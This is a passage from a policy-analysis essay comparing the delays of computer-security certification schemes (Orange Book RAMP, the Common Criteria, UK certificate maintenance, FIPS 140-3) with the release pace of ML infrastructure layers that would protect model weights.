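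Evidence is scarcest on whether the vendors' analysts had sound judgement. Bergendahl and colleagues assumed that a vendor learned from its evaluation which technical questions to ask. That is plausible as long as the analysts who went through it stayed. But a company could keep its place in RAMP after replacing them with newly trained analysts who knew the evaluation only from its documents. The EPL recorded the releases that passed, so it does not show how often an audit or the TRB caught a bad judgement. A better test would have been to give the same release to the vendor's analysts and an independent team, then compare the problems each found.

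Whether RAMP was fast enough depended on the vendor. If AT&T had submitted System V/MLS 1.2.0 for its six-week review on the day it shipped, and had kept releasing a new version about every 13 months, its current release would have been rated about 89 per cent of the time. If the listing had come six months after shipping, the share would have been about 53 per cent. A vendor that released every quarter but submitted only one release a year would have left three releases in four unrated. Wang's case is the only one of the four in which the EPL shows that no releases were skipped.

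Market demand was the weakest part of the argument for the higher classes. Lipner reports that by 1990 commercial customers clearly did not need mandatory controls and would not use them. The controls could hinder even military work. In the Military Message Experiment, the Naval Research Laboratory found that a system based on the policy model behind the B classes was almost unusable for handling email at several classifications. Smith observes that nearly every system to complete a high-assurance evaluation became a special-purpose product for the military or intelligence agencies, and that the few exceptions failed commercially.

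A vendor had to recover the cost of every maintenance cycle from these few customers. IBM stayed out of RAMP. The NSA's entry for MVS/ESA does not give the reasons, but the decision suggests that even a large vendor could doubt that rating maintenance would pay for itself. AT&T and Unisys evidently thought it worthwhile for at least one cycle.

### Evaluation in the field

The main rival to RAMP was a proposal for an independent design review followed by evaluation in the field. *Criteria to Evaluate Computer and Network Security* (1991), a chapter of the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk*, made this proposal for the level of security that most commercial customers wanted. It suggested that a good design review might leave the vendor needing only minimal checks of the implementation before release, such as quality assurance and beta testing. Evaluation would continue after installation,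 with customers reporting security incidents and the vendor fixing the flaws in later releases.

Under the committee's proposal, a release that changed what the product did would get an incremental design review, and one that only fixed bugs would go through normal field testing. The committee expected this to accommodate new releases more easily than RAMP did. Independent reviewers would have studied the design of AT&T's new declassification feature, whereas RAMP relied on AT&T's own analysts to do the detailed work. Unisys could have shipped its fixes without preparing a maintenance report, though its new features might have needed a short review.

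This speed would have meant that early customers ran software that had undergone less evaluation. The National Research Council expected the most cautious customers to wait, so the first users would tend to be less cautious and might also be less likely to notice and report a break-in. At a site with classified data, the harm could be permanent, because fixing the vulnerability in a later release would not recover a Top Secret file that had already leaked.

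Serious flaws can also go unnoticed for years in the field. The Pentagon had used Multics long before the NCSC's team began its penetration tests in 1984, yet the team confirmed 70 flaws. A skilled spy who found one would have had good reason to avoid causing an incident that anyone might report.

The committee wanted to start with a broad set of security principles built from the C2 and B1 criteria, and it recommended field evaluation for the short term. It argued that many attacks on systems with modest security exploited implementation flaws that diligent reporting and repair could remove. It also hoped that vendors would eventually ask for stricter evaluation of their implementations to earn higher ratings. For an ordinary business system at C2, field evaluation was arguably better than waiting for a rating, but it was much less suitable for a machine that kept Secret-cleared users away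 from Top Secret files.

The committee's comparison of RAMP with its own scheme relied on predictions about both. When the committee wrote, the NCSC had extended only a handful of ratings, and the committee's scheme depended on an incident-reporting system that it was still proposing.

### The late extension to B2

By the time the NSA opened RAMP to B2, B3 and A1 in September 1992, vendors had almost stopped starting new products at those levels. Lipner identifies none started after the NCSC shifted its emphasis to C2. The remaining products mostly belonged to existing lines. Versions of SCOMP completed several evaluations in the 1990s, and Trusted Information Systems completed two B2 evaluations of its Xenix system.

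Subtracting the lower classes from Lipner's yearly totals leaves 15 ratings at B2 or above since 1984, nine of them between 1993 and 1998. He does not separate RAMP extensions from full evaluations, so we can't tell how many of the nine were extensions. A low number of extensions wouldn't prove that the procedure was too demanding for these classes, since there were so few products to extend.

RAMP's rules for the higher classes also came too late to have caused the shortage, which Lipner blames on weak demand. But the delay in extending RAMP may have worsened it, because a vendor at B2 had few customers to share the cost of repeated full evaluations.

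## Certification delay after the Orange Book

The NCSC performed every evaluation itself, charged vendors nothing, and tied each class to a fixed set of requirements. Any of these practices could have caused the long waits, and the United States changed all three in the late 1990s. Commercial laboratories took over most of the testing, vendors paid them, and vendors could choose which security functions to submit. If the delay had been specific to the NCSC, it should have shrunk after these changes.

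The new rules came from the Common Criteria, an international standard that merged the Orange Book with Europe's ITSEC and a set of Canadian criteria. Cisco's white paper *Global Government Certifications* (2008) explains that six governments wrote the standard so that vendors could sell to all of them after one evaluation. The vendor lists its security claims in a document called a security target. Customers or governments can also write a protection profile, which sets standard requirements for one kind of product, such as firewalls. A separate scale, from evaluation assurance level 1 (EAL1) to EAL7, sets how thoroughly evaluators check the claims. A product with few security functions can therefore have a higher level than one with many. Member countries accept each other's certificates up to EAL4.

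The NSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) formed the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP) in 1997 to run the American scheme. An accredited laboratory evaluates the product, and NIAP's validators check the laboratory's work before NIAP issues a certificate. From July 2002, federal policy required systems that handle national security information to use evaluated products.

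### Evaluation times in 2006

The fullest early account of the American scheme is the Government Accountability Office's *Information Assurance* (2006). It reports 127 evaluated products in February 2006 and another 142 in evaluation, up from about 20 in evaluation in fiscal year 2002. By August, according to the scheme's director in Dale (2006), *U.S. Common Criteria Evaluation & Validation Scheme (CCEVS) Update*, NIAP had issued 154 certificates and had 140 products in evaluation. If the two counts are comparable, NIAP issued 27 certificates in six months, roughly ten times the NCSC's average rate of about five ratings a year, though many of the new certificates were for firewalls and other products simpler than an operating system.

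Individual products did not get through evaluation much faster. When the number of products in a queue is steady, the average time each one spends there is W = L/λ, where L is the number in the queue and λ is the number that join each month. GAO reported that five to seven products entered evaluation each month, so with L at 142, the average is 20 to 28 months. This is only an estimate, because L includes products whose vendors had stalled, but other figures are close to it. Jackson (2007), in *The Common Criteria*, reported studies finding that a typical evaluation took two years and cost $250,000. In the laboratories' own figures, which GAO charted, evaluations at EAL2 to EAL4 took no more than 25 months.

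Vendors waited about as long for an EAL4 evaluation as they had for an Orange Book one, although EAL4 was less demanding. The NCSC had scheduled 21 months of formal evaluation for AT&T's B2 version of UNIX. B2 required penetration testing and a covert channel analysis, whereas at EAL4 evaluators independently searched only for obvious vulnerabilities.

People in the industry gave very different figures because they measured different periods. GAO found that vendors counted from deciding to seek a certificate to receiving it, while laboratories counted from the signing of the contract to the end of testing. The vendors' count included choosing a laboratory and writing documents, which took about six months on average. FCW's *GAO*, a trade-press article on the audit, reports a Cisco manager's view that 10 to 18 months was common and six would be ideal. It also reports that Helmut Kurth, laboratory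 director at the testing company atsec, said testing could take as little as two to four weeks.

NIAP's guidance added to the confusion by setting a goal of 30 to 90 days. A later post by atsec (2013) argued that this goal made sense only for validation at EAL1, after the laboratory had finished its work. A vendor that took it as a forecast for the whole project would have greatly underestimated the time needed.

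### Still behind the current release

Ten of the 18 federal agencies that told GAO they had bought evaluated products complained that the products on NIAP's list were not the most current versions. Seven said the list lacked products they needed. The survey is better evidence of version lag than any that survives from the Orange Book years because its answers came from buyers, but it did not measure how many releases behind the listed versions were.

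Cisco's white paper gives the example of a product that has a new software release every three to four months, with each release sold for 24 months. Government testing can begin only after a release has a certificate for its cryptography and has started a Common Criteria evaluation, so testing starts about 12 months after the release ships. Government buyers can get the release six months later. At that release rate, it is by then four to six releases behind, and buyers have six months left before Cisco stops selling it.

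Cisco chose the example and had an interest in faster certification, though it called the scenario fairly typical. Much of the delay in the example arises because the product had to collect certificates from several programmes in order, so the release could be late even if a laboratory finished its own work on time. The NCSC's vendors had faced a single programme.

### Narrower evaluations

An evaluation takes less time if it covers fewer functions. GAO noted that vendors often put functions in the security target that agencies did not need, which raised the cost. A vendor could also withdraw a function after the laboratory found a flaw in it, and then had to fix only the flaws in what remained. The product could still earn a Common Criteria certificate with a shorter list of claims, whereas a product that missed a requirement of an Orange Book class could not be rated in that class. Buyers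 had to read the security target to learn what the Common Criteria evaluators had left out.

By 2013 the standard's management board wanted to limit assurance levels and require products to conform to existing protection profiles. In the presentation *Faster Evaluations*, Cavness (2013), an atsec employee, expected the limits to reduce laboratories' work and the profiles to make evaluations more repeatable. With a common profile, a vendor also knows in advance what evaluators will ask for. The vendors who argued with the NCSC over named objects and object reuse would have welcomed this.

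The drawback is that evaluators no longer search as widely for flaws. According to GAO's summary of the levels, EAL2 gives low to moderate assurance, and EAL4 gives moderate to high assurance, with an examination of the product's design. Testing against a fixed profile can confirm that a firewall blocks the traffic it should, but it is less likely to expose a flaw that nobody thought of when writing the profile. For an operating system that must keep Secret users away from Top Secret files, much of an evaluation's value comes from an open-ended search like the one that exposed the Multics flaws. For a product that guards less sensitive data, a narrower evaluation of a current version may be more useful than a thorough evaluation of an old one.

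American certificates have also had expiry dates. A VMware security program received its certificate on 28 July 2021, and the certificate expired exactly two years later, according to sec-certs, an online archive of certification data. An expiry date prevents a cancelled product from staying listed for years, as Multics did, but it doesn't make the next certification faster.

### Britain's version of rating maintenance

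Britain introduced its own scheme for maintaining certificates in July 1996, when it was still using the ITSEC. According to the UK IT Security Evaluation and Certification Scheme's *UK Certificate Maintenance Scheme* (1996), users otherwise had to choose between a new version with no assurance and a certified version that was obsolete and might no longer be secure.

As in RAMP, someone on the vendor's side analysed every change. Britain called this person the Developer Security Analyst and allowed an outside consultant to do the job. The analyst classed each component of the product as security-enforcing if it provided protection, security-relevant if it could undermine that protection, or security-irrelevant if it could malfunction without affecting it. The analyst then explained in a Security Impact Analysis why each change left the product's assurance intact.

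The two schemes differed most in how they handled new versions. Under RAMP, the Technical Review Board reviewed each release, which took up to six weeks. Under the British scheme, a new version gained approved status automatically if its changes stayed within set limits and the vendor had no outstanding breaches of the rules. A commercial laboratory audited the process within six months and then normally once a year. Every one to three years, the laboratory also re-evaluated the latest version, using the analyst's work as a guide. For example, if version 1.0 had a certificate, versions 1.1 and 1.2 might be approved on the analyst's word, and the laboratory would re-evaluate version 2.0.

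The vendor had to seek re-evaluation sooner if it:

- added security features or significantly modified existing ones
- changed the product's security objectives
- took on an entirely new kind of threat or a significantly different environment
- made major changes to the architecture of the components that enforced security
- wanted a higher assurance level

These limits were tighter than RAMP's on new security features. AT&T's System V/MLS kept its B1 rating under RAMP after adding a declassification feature. In Britain, a laboratory would have had to re-evaluate a version with such a feature. Britain thus approved routine releases quickly and reserved independent analysis for the changes most likely to cause harm.

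Approved status was weaker than a certificate. The UK IT Security Evaluation and Certification Scheme acknowledged that a re-evaluation might show that an approved version did not meet its security target, yet it told users to treat approval and certification as equivalent for practical purposes. An analyst's mistake could therefore go undetected for up to three years unless an audit sampled it. At its launch, the scheme estimated that its re-evaluations would cost 30 to 50 per cent less than earlier ones at E3, a middle level of the ITSEC.

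The American Common Criteria scheme also had a maintenance programme. According to GAO, a vendor with a new version could have the whole product re-evaluated or only the changes validated. For the second option, the vendor had to join the programme, explain how it planned to maintain the product, and report on what it would maintain. The laboratory atsec nevertheless told GAO that a quick way to re-evaluate updates still had to be developed. The ten agencies' complaints about old versions suggest that the programme was not keeping the list current.

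### The queue for cryptographic modules

The clearest recent evidence comes from FIPS 140-3, a narrower standard that sets US requirements for cryptographic modules. These are the hardware or software components that encrypt data, sign messages and manage keys. A module is much smaller than an operating system, and the tests are highly prescriptive. A laboratory tests each module and sends a report to the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which NIST runs with the Canadian government. The programme reviews the report, exchanges comments with the laboratory, and issues a certificate.

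According to *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process*, a presentation from another testing laboratory (Lawlor 2025), a typical validation at the lowest of the standard's four levels took about a year in late 2025. Testing took two to four months, and most of the rest was waiting. One module from Amazon's cloud business, which had joined the programme's list by 24 May 2025, waited 329 days for a reviewer and then spent 48 days in review and comments, so waiting made up 87 per cent of the total (sec-certs, *FIPS 140 MIP entry*).

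The table gives the number of modules that had left the laboratory but did not yet have a certificate. The last figure comes from NIST's *Modules in Process List*.

| Date | Modules in process | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2025 | 236 | Lawlor |
| 24 July 2026 | 244 | sec-certs |
| 10 August 2026 | 217 | sec-certs |
| 24 November 2026 | 182 | NIST |

The total hardly changed for ten months, then fell by a quarter over the next four months. Waits for a first review had begun to shorten before that. An Intel module that joined the list by June 2025 waited 250 days, and a TuxCare module that joined in October 2025 waited 207 days. The software company SafeLogic submitted a module on 19 May 2026 and expected a certificate by the end of the year (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*). Reviewers had already reached the comment stage six months after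 submission.

By 24 November, only 12 of the 174 publicly listed modules were waiting for review to begin, eight of them for less than a month. The other four, all from the memory maker SK hynix, had waited between about 11 and 15 months. A laboratory must pay a fee before review can start, so an unpaid fee may explain these waits. Another 72 modules were in review, none for more than four months. Laboratories had comments to answer on 50 more, and 15 were awaiting resubmission. The longest waits now depend more on laboratories and vendors than on the government.

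A few modules were delayed far longer than average. One from Amazon Linux joined the list in February 2024, waited more than a year for review, spent 319 days in discussion with reviewers and then returned to the queue. It was still in the comment stage in August 2026, two and a half years after joining the list.

### How the programme shortened the queue

The programme's first large measure was to issue interim certificates, from June 2024, for modules submitted before that year. These lasted two years instead of five because the review was less rigorous and so gave less assurance, as atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* explained to vendors. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, an overview updated in April 2026, credits the interim option with greatly speeding up processing, but Lawlor thought it had not significantly reduced waiting times. Both could be right,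 since clearing the oldest submissions would not necessarily help a vendor that joined the queue afterwards.

In October 2025 the programme told laboratories that it would carry out focused reviews of some modules, such as software at the lowest level. Lawlor reports that the programme aimed to cut the queue to six months by the end of 2025 and to clear it by the middle of 2026. The TuxCare module was still waiting in April 2026, so the programme missed the first target for at least some modules, but by November it had nearly cleared the queue.

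Other measures aimed to save reviewers' time without reducing what they checked. Laboratories began submitting reports in a structured format, so software could check them for missing or inconsistent entries before a reviewer saw them. According to atsec's *First SP800-140Br1 Compliant FIPS 140-3 Certificates*, this also reduced duplicated information. NIST and several companies have since built prototypes for collecting test evidence and submitting it automatically. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, a draft by Celi, Calis and colleagues that NIST published in April 2026, gives as the reason that reviews had struggled to keep pace with the number of modules and with faster software releases. The NSA had given much the same reason for RAMP more than 30 years earlier.

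Certificates lag behind the software even when the queue is shorter. Apple's modules for version 27 of its operating systems entered laboratory testing in October 2026, according to NIST's *IUT List*, while its modules for version 26 were still in the review or comment stage. The same overlap occurred with the cryptographic module for the Go programming language, which had fewer than 40 modules ahead of it in November 2025 and went into review on 4 December. By 21 February 2026 reviewers had sent no comments, and a newer version had already passed its algorithm tests.

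### The certificate and the patch

An old certificate does the most harm when the certified version has a known flaw. Where a federal agency requires encryption, NIST requires it to use a validated module. NIST treats data encrypted without a validated module as unencrypted.

Suppose an agency uses version 2.0 of a validated module and someone discovers that it can leak encryption keys. The vendor fixes the bug in a few lines of code and ships version 2.1 within a week. If the agency installs 2.1 before it is validated, its records are safer, but under the rule they count as plaintext. If it stays on 2.0, its certificate is valid, but an attacker may be able to read all its records. If the programme revokes the certificate for 2.0, the agency can't use that version either, and has no compliant option until the fix is validated or it finds another validated module.

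The rule is defensible because cryptographic code is easy to get wrong, a hurried fix can introduce a second flaw, and vendors could otherwise describe any new version as equivalent to the validated one. But it treats a module with a one-line repair the same as one that nobody has ever tested. The programme does have procedures for updating a validation after a security fix, and Lawlor advises vendors to plan for such fixes over the five-year life of a certificate. How much these procedures help depends on whether updating the validation takes days or months.

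Vendors can avoid part of the conflict by making the module as small as possible. If the certificate covers only a cryptographic library, the vendor can repair the rest of the operating system without affecting the certificate. Lawlor also recommends the smallest usable boundary, but to speed up validation. A smaller module makes the certificate less informative to a buyer, because most of the product's flaws will be in code the laboratory never examined.

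Britain's 1996 rules dealt with the problem more directly. The analyst had to ensure that the vendor removed or neutralised known vulnerabilities and that users received the means to protect themselves. A repaired version normally kept its approved status without waiting for a laboratory, and officials could withhold approval from new versions while an exploitable flaw remained. For products outside the scheme, they could withdraw the certificate from a version with a newly discovered vulnerability. The NCSC had normally left an existing rating in place while the vendor worked on a fix. A maintained British certificate gave vendors a reason to patch quickly, whereas the NIST rule can encourage users to delay patching.

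### Causes that outlasted the NCSC

Commercial laboratories solved the NCSC's shortage of people to test products. They could hire as demand grew, and the rise in output by 2006 suggests that they did. But governments kept the final check for themselves and did not expand it to match. GAO found that NIAP lost about four government validators and six contractors in fiscal year 2005, and 142 products were soon in evaluation. Many of those who remained were close to retirement, the job did not attract new graduates, and a replacement needed 12 to 24 months of training. Lawlor estimated in 2025 that the whole cryptographic programme had about 15 people.

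The fees vendors paid to laboratories could not fund more of these reviewers. NIAP wanted legislation that would let it charge for validation and use the money to hire staff. The cryptographic programme already charges a fee, but a long queue still formed, so fees alone were evidently not enough to prevent delays.

Unprepared vendors were the other persistent cause of delay. One laboratory told GAO that all 90 products it had evaluated had flaws in their documentation. Cavness estimated that certifiers needed three months for their work and developers needed a year or more to produce complete evidence, since developers put shipping the product first and could lose the necessary staff to layoffs. In 2006, atsec's laboratory director had recommended evaluating products during development, which would bring the certificate closer to the release date, but developers are least able to help then.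 Waiting until the product ships makes the evidence easier to finish but increases the risk that the product is discontinued before the certificate arrives. The NCSC had faced the same choice and moved the preparation ahead of the evaluation's official start.

Disputes over what a requirement means have decreased but not ended. Cavness lists official interpretations among the causes of delay, such as those on how a product generates random numbers. Protection profiles and prescriptive tests leave less room for argument than the Orange Book did, but only for kinds of products that already have written requirements.

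The main cause of delay varies by scheme. In Cavness's account of the Common Criteria, the vendor's evidence took the most time, while for cryptographic modules in 2025 it was the wait for a government reviewer. That wait was partly a matter of policy, since the programme shortened it within about a year by reviewing some modules less closely. The NCSC could have done the same for its lower classes, but it would have known less about the systems it rated.

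## How fast ML infrastructure changes compared with certification

A machine-learning model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it, so a developer may want to guard them as strictly as a government guards Top Secret files. If the weights carried a high label, mandatory access control would stop any program that had read them from writing anywhere with a lower label. Under the Orange Book approach, outside evaluators would have to examine everything that enforces the labels, and much of that software changes every few months.

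### Layers that could leak the weights

Large models run on clusters of accelerators, chips built to do enormous numbers of simple calculations at once. The labels would protect the weights on such a cluster only if each of these layers worked correctly:

- Processor and accelerator firmware helps enforce the boundaries between regions of memory. A fault could let one program read weights that another had loaded.
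- The hypervisor divides one computer into several virtual machines. It could map memory that holds the weights into the wrong one.
- The operating system kernel checks the labels themselves, so a missing check could open the weights file to any user.
- The accelerator driver moves the weights between main memory and the accelerator. If it failed to clear the accelerator's memory after a job, the next job could read what was left, which is the Orange Book's object reuse problem on newer hardware.
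- Container software keeps programs apart on a shared kernel and decides which files each can see. It could give the wrong program the directory with the weights in it.
- The cluster scheduler assigns jobs to machines. It could start an outsider's job with credentials that give access to the weights.
- The training or serving framework has to read the weights to use them, and could copy them into a log or an answer.

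During training, the framework could stay outside the trusted computing base (TCB), because even if it contained a Trojan horse, everything it wrote would keep the high label. Serving is harder because answers go to customers with no clearance, which the rule on writing forbids. The developer would need a trusted exception that releases only answers, much as AT&T needed one to declassify text in System V/MLS.

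A small, separate program could make that exception and leave the serving framework untrusted. But a compromised framework could still hide pieces of the weights in its answers, so the trusted program would also have to limit how much data went out. At a million hidden bits per second, copying a terabyte of weights (8 trillion bits) would take about three months.

### Release schedules

Intel bundles its firmware fixes into numbered platform updates. In the records used here, Intel (2026) published the first advisory for the year's first update on 10 February. Supermicro's *Intel Platform Update (IPU) Update 2026.2 May 2026* (2026) covers the second update, and an advisory from Intel (2026) dated 11 August belongs to the third. NVIDIA delivers some of its accelerators' firmware with the driver, so the two change together.

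Xen is a convenient open-source example of a hypervisor. Xen Project's *Release Planning* allows about six months for development and two for stabilisation. Under the policy in Xen Project's *Xen 4.22*, developers fix all kinds of bugs in a release for three years, then only security flaws for another two.

The Linux kernel changes faster, with a mainline version that adds new features every nine to ten weeks, according to *Active kernel releases*, a page on the Linux Kernel Archives. About once a year, the maintainers choose a version to receive long-term fixes. The six on the current list are projected to be maintained for three to six years.

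NVIDIA's *Driver Lifecycle* describes several branches of its data-centre driver. NVIDIA releases a new branch for early adopters roughly every quarter. It also releases two production branches a year, each of which receives fixes for a year, and supports at least one branch per hardware architecture for three years.

Containers commonly run under containerd, which manages them on each machine, and Kubernetes, which schedules them across the cluster. Since April 2026, containerd's maintainers have scheduled a release every four months to match Kubernetes. They support one release a year for at least two years and the others for eight months. Kubernetes' *Patch Releases* lists about 14 months of support, with patches roughly monthly. Some clusters use Slurm, a scheduler from scientific computing, instead of Kubernetes. *CUG 2026 Slurm and Slinky Roadmap Update* (Jacobsen, 2026) lists a six-month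 release cycle and 18 months of support for Slurm.

Frameworks change fastest. PyTorch's developers planned to release their training framework every two months in 2026, instead of quarterly. Luu (2026) reports in *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* that the developers of vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, have kept to a two-week release cycle since November 2025.

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in a speech that the company's accelerators follow a "one-year rhythm" (Constellation Research, *Nvidia outlines roadmap including Rubin GPU platform, new Arm-based CPU Vera*). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia enterprise GPU and CPU roadmaps* lists Hopper chips in 2022 and 2023, Blackwell in 2024 and 2025, and Rubin in 2026 and 2027, so the architecture changes every two years, with a revised chip in between.

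### The lag for each layer

The table gives the lag measure (certification time divided by release interval, rounded down) for two certification times. The first is the 33 months the National Computer Security Center (NCSC) took to evaluate Multics. The second is the year Lawlor gave for a typical cryptographic validation at the lowest level in late 2025.

| Layer | New release every | Support | Releases behind after 33 months | Releases behind after 12 months |
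|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor firmware (Intel) | 3 months | Not stated | 11 | 4 |
| Hypervisor (Xen) | 8 months | 5 years | 4 | 1 |
| Kernel (Linux mainline) | 9–10 weeks | 3–6 years for current long-term versions | 14–15 | 5 |
| Accelerator driver (NVIDIA production branch) | 6 months | 1 year, or 3 for a long-term branch | 5 | 2 |
| Container software (containerd) | 4 months | 8 months, or at least 2 years for a long-term release | 8 | 3 |
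| Scheduler (Kubernetes) | 4 months | 14 months | 8 | 3 |
| Scheduler (Slurm) | 6 months | 18 months | 5 | 2 |
| Training framework (PyTorch) | 2 months | Not stated | 16 | 6 |
| Serving framework (vLLM) | 2 weeks | Not stated | 71 | 26 |
| Accelerator (NVIDIA) | 1 year | Not stated | 2 | 1 |

These figures assume that certification starts the day a release ships and that nobody changes the release before certification ends. Neither was true of Multics, so its rated release was much less than 33 months old. The 12-month column is optimistic because the validation covers a small module with prescriptive tests, whereas evaluators of a kernel or hypervisor would have far more code to examine.

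Several releases would reach the end of their support before certification or soon after it. Kubernetes 1.37 was released on 26 August 2026 (Kubernetes, 2026). If certification began that day and took exactly a year, it would finish two days before the version entered maintenance mode and two months before support ended. On the same schedule, containerd 2.4, released that September, would be certified four months after its support ended. NVIDIA would stop fixing a production driver branch at about the time the branch was certified.

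An operator has to keep all the layers current. The operator of a training cluster that uses Intel processors, Xen, mainline Linux, NVIDIA's production drivers, containerd, Kubernetes and PyTorch would face about 25 new releases a year, or one every two weeks. Adding vLLM would raise the rate to about one a week.

Most of the individual release intervals would have been familiar to the NCSC. Hammer wrote in 1989 that vendors often marketed new releases every few months, and Linux, Kubernetes and containerd also have new releases every few months. The number of separately released parts and the pace of framework releases have changed more.

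Each release also contains many changes. Luu reports that vLLM's developers merged 1,918 changes in June 2026, or 64 a day. At that rate, a two-week release would contain about 900. PyTorch 2.14 contains 2,995 changes from 487 contributors, according to PyTorch (2026). Under the Rating Maintenance Phase (RAMP), an analyst would have had to assess how each change affected security, though many of these assessments would be quick.

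vLLM's test builds could also change without anyone on the project changing them. Luu describes a test that passed on a Monday and failed that Wednesday because the build had automatically picked up a newly released version of the FlashInfer library. vLLM's developers now pin every dependency in their tests to an exact version. Evaluators would need at least this level of version control to define an evaluated configuration.

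An operator also cannot always upgrade one layer without changing the others. PyTorch (2026) directs owners of newer accelerators such as Blackwell to builds of version 2.12 that need NVIDIA driver 580.65.06 or higher on Linux. If the certified driver were older, the operator would have to give up those builds or leave the evaluated configuration.

### Certified versions in 2026

For 2026, the clearest evidence about certification of these layers concerns cryptographic modules, which can encrypt weights in storage or on a network. Certification lags behind software releases even for these small components. The Amazon Linux module that joined the validation programme's list in February 2024 still had no certificate in August 2026. Linux developers release a mainline kernel every nine to ten weeks, so they would have released 13 or 14 in those 30 months. They chose two of these, 6.12 and 6.18,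 for long-term support.

Kubernetes and containerd are both written in Go, whose cryptographic module had a newer version before reviewers had commented on the old one. Early in 2026, Kubernetes's maintainers issued unscheduled patches for versions 1.33, 1.34 and 1.35 that only updated Go to fix several security flaws. If all three versions had held Orange Book ratings, the patched versions would not have inherited them.

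A certificate for a cryptographic module also covers much less than enforcing labels would require. The weights normally have to be decrypted before an accelerator can compute with them, and validating the encryption does not test whether the kernel, driver and firmware then prevent other jobs from accessing them.

The release policies for Kubernetes and containerd mention no security certificate, and neither does the announcement of PyTorch 2.12. A company that packages one of these projects may still hold a certificate for its own version. Luu describes three gates that a vLLM release must pass: the full test suite, performance benchmarks and checks on the accuracy of models' answers. None of these is a security evaluation. The lag figures for these layers are therefore projected rather than observed gaps between a certified version and the current one.

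The performance and accuracy gates are recent. Within days of releasing version 0.20.0 in May 2026, vLLM's developers issued two emergency patches because one model no longer worked when split across several Blackwell chips and another ran much more slowly on GB200 systems, which also use Blackwell. A certifier that had frozen 0.20.0 on release day would have spent months examining a version with known faults that some users could not run.

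### When AI finds the flaws

AI is increasing the number of urgent fixes. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, November 2026) that AI had helped find sweeping vulnerabilities in PHP, a language behind many websites. The security company Calif had also used AI to help uncover a bug in Java, and on 17 November US cyber authorities urged organisations to install the fix. Neither language is a layer in the table, but much of the software listed there is open source, so anyone can search it for flaws with the same tools.

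The number of known, unfixed flaws in a certified system depends on how often people discover flaws and how long each takes to fix. Suppose people discover a serious flaw in a certified configuration every two months, and extending the certificate to a repaired version takes six months. An operator who waits for the certificate will have about three known, unfixed flaws at any time. If AI triples the rate of discovery, the number rises to about nine. To bring it back to three, the certifier would have to extend the certificate within two months.

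Each open flaw may also become more dangerous, because attackers can study a patch to learn what it repairs. Hammer warned of this risk in 1989. According to a Google report that Grantham-Philips and colleagues cite, attackers now use language models and AI agents to reverse-engineer security patches. Waiting for a certificate after a fix is public therefore gives attackers more time to exploit the flaw.

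Installing every patch immediately can also cause outages. On 17 November 2026, an internal network that the National Security Agency (NSA) uses for classified information went offline. The agency attributed this to scheduled maintenance, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems did not "come back up" as expected after being patched for the PHP flaws. The NSA's Orange Book programme treated patched products as unevaluated, but the agency now has to patch its own classified systems quickly enough to risk breaking them. Barmann (2026), in *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages*, expects many more such failures as AI agents find vulnerabilities and companies hurry to repair them.

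Microsoft traced its 11 November outage partly to a latent defect in a network fix that it had begun deploying over the summer, and said that AI had not caused the outage. Slower patching alone would not have helped, because the fix had already been in use for months, but more testing might have caught the defect.

Firmware fixes take more steps to reach a machine. Intel writes the new microcode, a server maker builds it into the machine's start-up software, and the operator installs it. Supermicro's notice for the May update listed repaired versions for several boards but none yet for a board with a newer Intel processor. Certification would add another step.

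Some of these flaws affect the protections that weights would depend on. Intel's August advisory covers overlaps between protected memory ranges. It lists denial of service as the main impact, though the detailed entry also mentions a possible escalation of privilege. Supermicro's *Intel Platform Update (IPU) Update 2026.1 February 2026* (2026) includes a flaw in Intel's Trust Domain Extensions, a technology for isolating a virtual machine even from its hypervisor. Intel rated both flaws medium, so an operator could reasonably decide that either one alone was not worth losing a certificate to fix, but that decision gets harder as medium-rated flaws accumulate.

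### Where the comparison is weaker

PyTorch and vLLM have the largest lags in the table, but these matter only if the frameworks are inside the TCB. A developer that kept them outside could update vLLM every two weeks without changing the certified part. The remaining layers would have lags closer to those of the 1980s, though the developer would still have to trust whatever component released the answers.

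Some layers also get support for much longer than their release intervals suggest. A Xen release certified after 33 months would have 27 months of security fixes left. According to FOSS Force (2026), Red Hat supports a major release of its enterprise Linux for ten years as standard, and SUSE designed its latest for up to 16 years of support. Canonical offers paying customers 15 years for Ubuntu. An operator with a certified enterprise Linux could be several versions behind and still get fixes for most of a decade.

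Code under long-term support still changes. NVIDIA's long-term drivers and Intel's firmware get updates about every quarter, and Kubernetes gets them about every month. Those three layers alone produce about 20 updates a year, each of which would have ended a rating under the Orange Book's basic rule. Maintenance updates make smaller changes than new versions do, so they should take less time to analyse.

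New accelerators make it harder to stay on an old branch, because they need drivers that support them. A 33-month evaluation of a Blackwell system, begun when the chips came out in 2024, would end no earlier than late 2026, when Rubin was already on sale. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that the new platform accounted for about a sixth of NVIDIA's revenue in its first quarter. Much of the rest presumably came from Blackwell, so a buyer could probably still have bought the certified generation, but it would have been slower than the hardware competitors were installing.

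Large operators can sometimes get support for an old version extended. General support for containerd 2.0 ended in November 2025, but two maintainers are continuing it until March 2027, mainly for one version of Kubernetes on Google's cloud. They may reject changes that this use does not need. Such a narrow branch would suit a certifier better than the main project. It also shows that a cloud company can run a different release from the one everyone else considers current.

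A company that trains its own models may run a modified kernel, its own scheduler and a private serving framework. There is then no vendor to submit a product and no newer release on sale, so version lag in the Orange Book sense does not apply. The closer precedent is the certification of a particular system at a particular site, which the Department of Defense kept separate from product evaluation. Assessors would measure the gap between the build they examined and the build now handling the weights. If the company updated daily and the assessment took a year, that gap would be 365 builds. But the company would also control the update schedule, so it could leave the parts that enforce the labels unchanged for months while it updated the rest. The NCSC's vendors had less freedom to do that because their customers were waiting for the next release.

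## Ways to keep assurance current as systems change

The release schedules of ML infrastructure support a pessimistic argument about guarding weights with labels. It has four premises:

1. Protecting weights with labels requires a certified system.
2. A certificate covers only the version the evaluators examined.
3. ML infrastructure can't stay on a fixed version.
4. Certifying a new version takes longer than the vendor takes to ship the next one.

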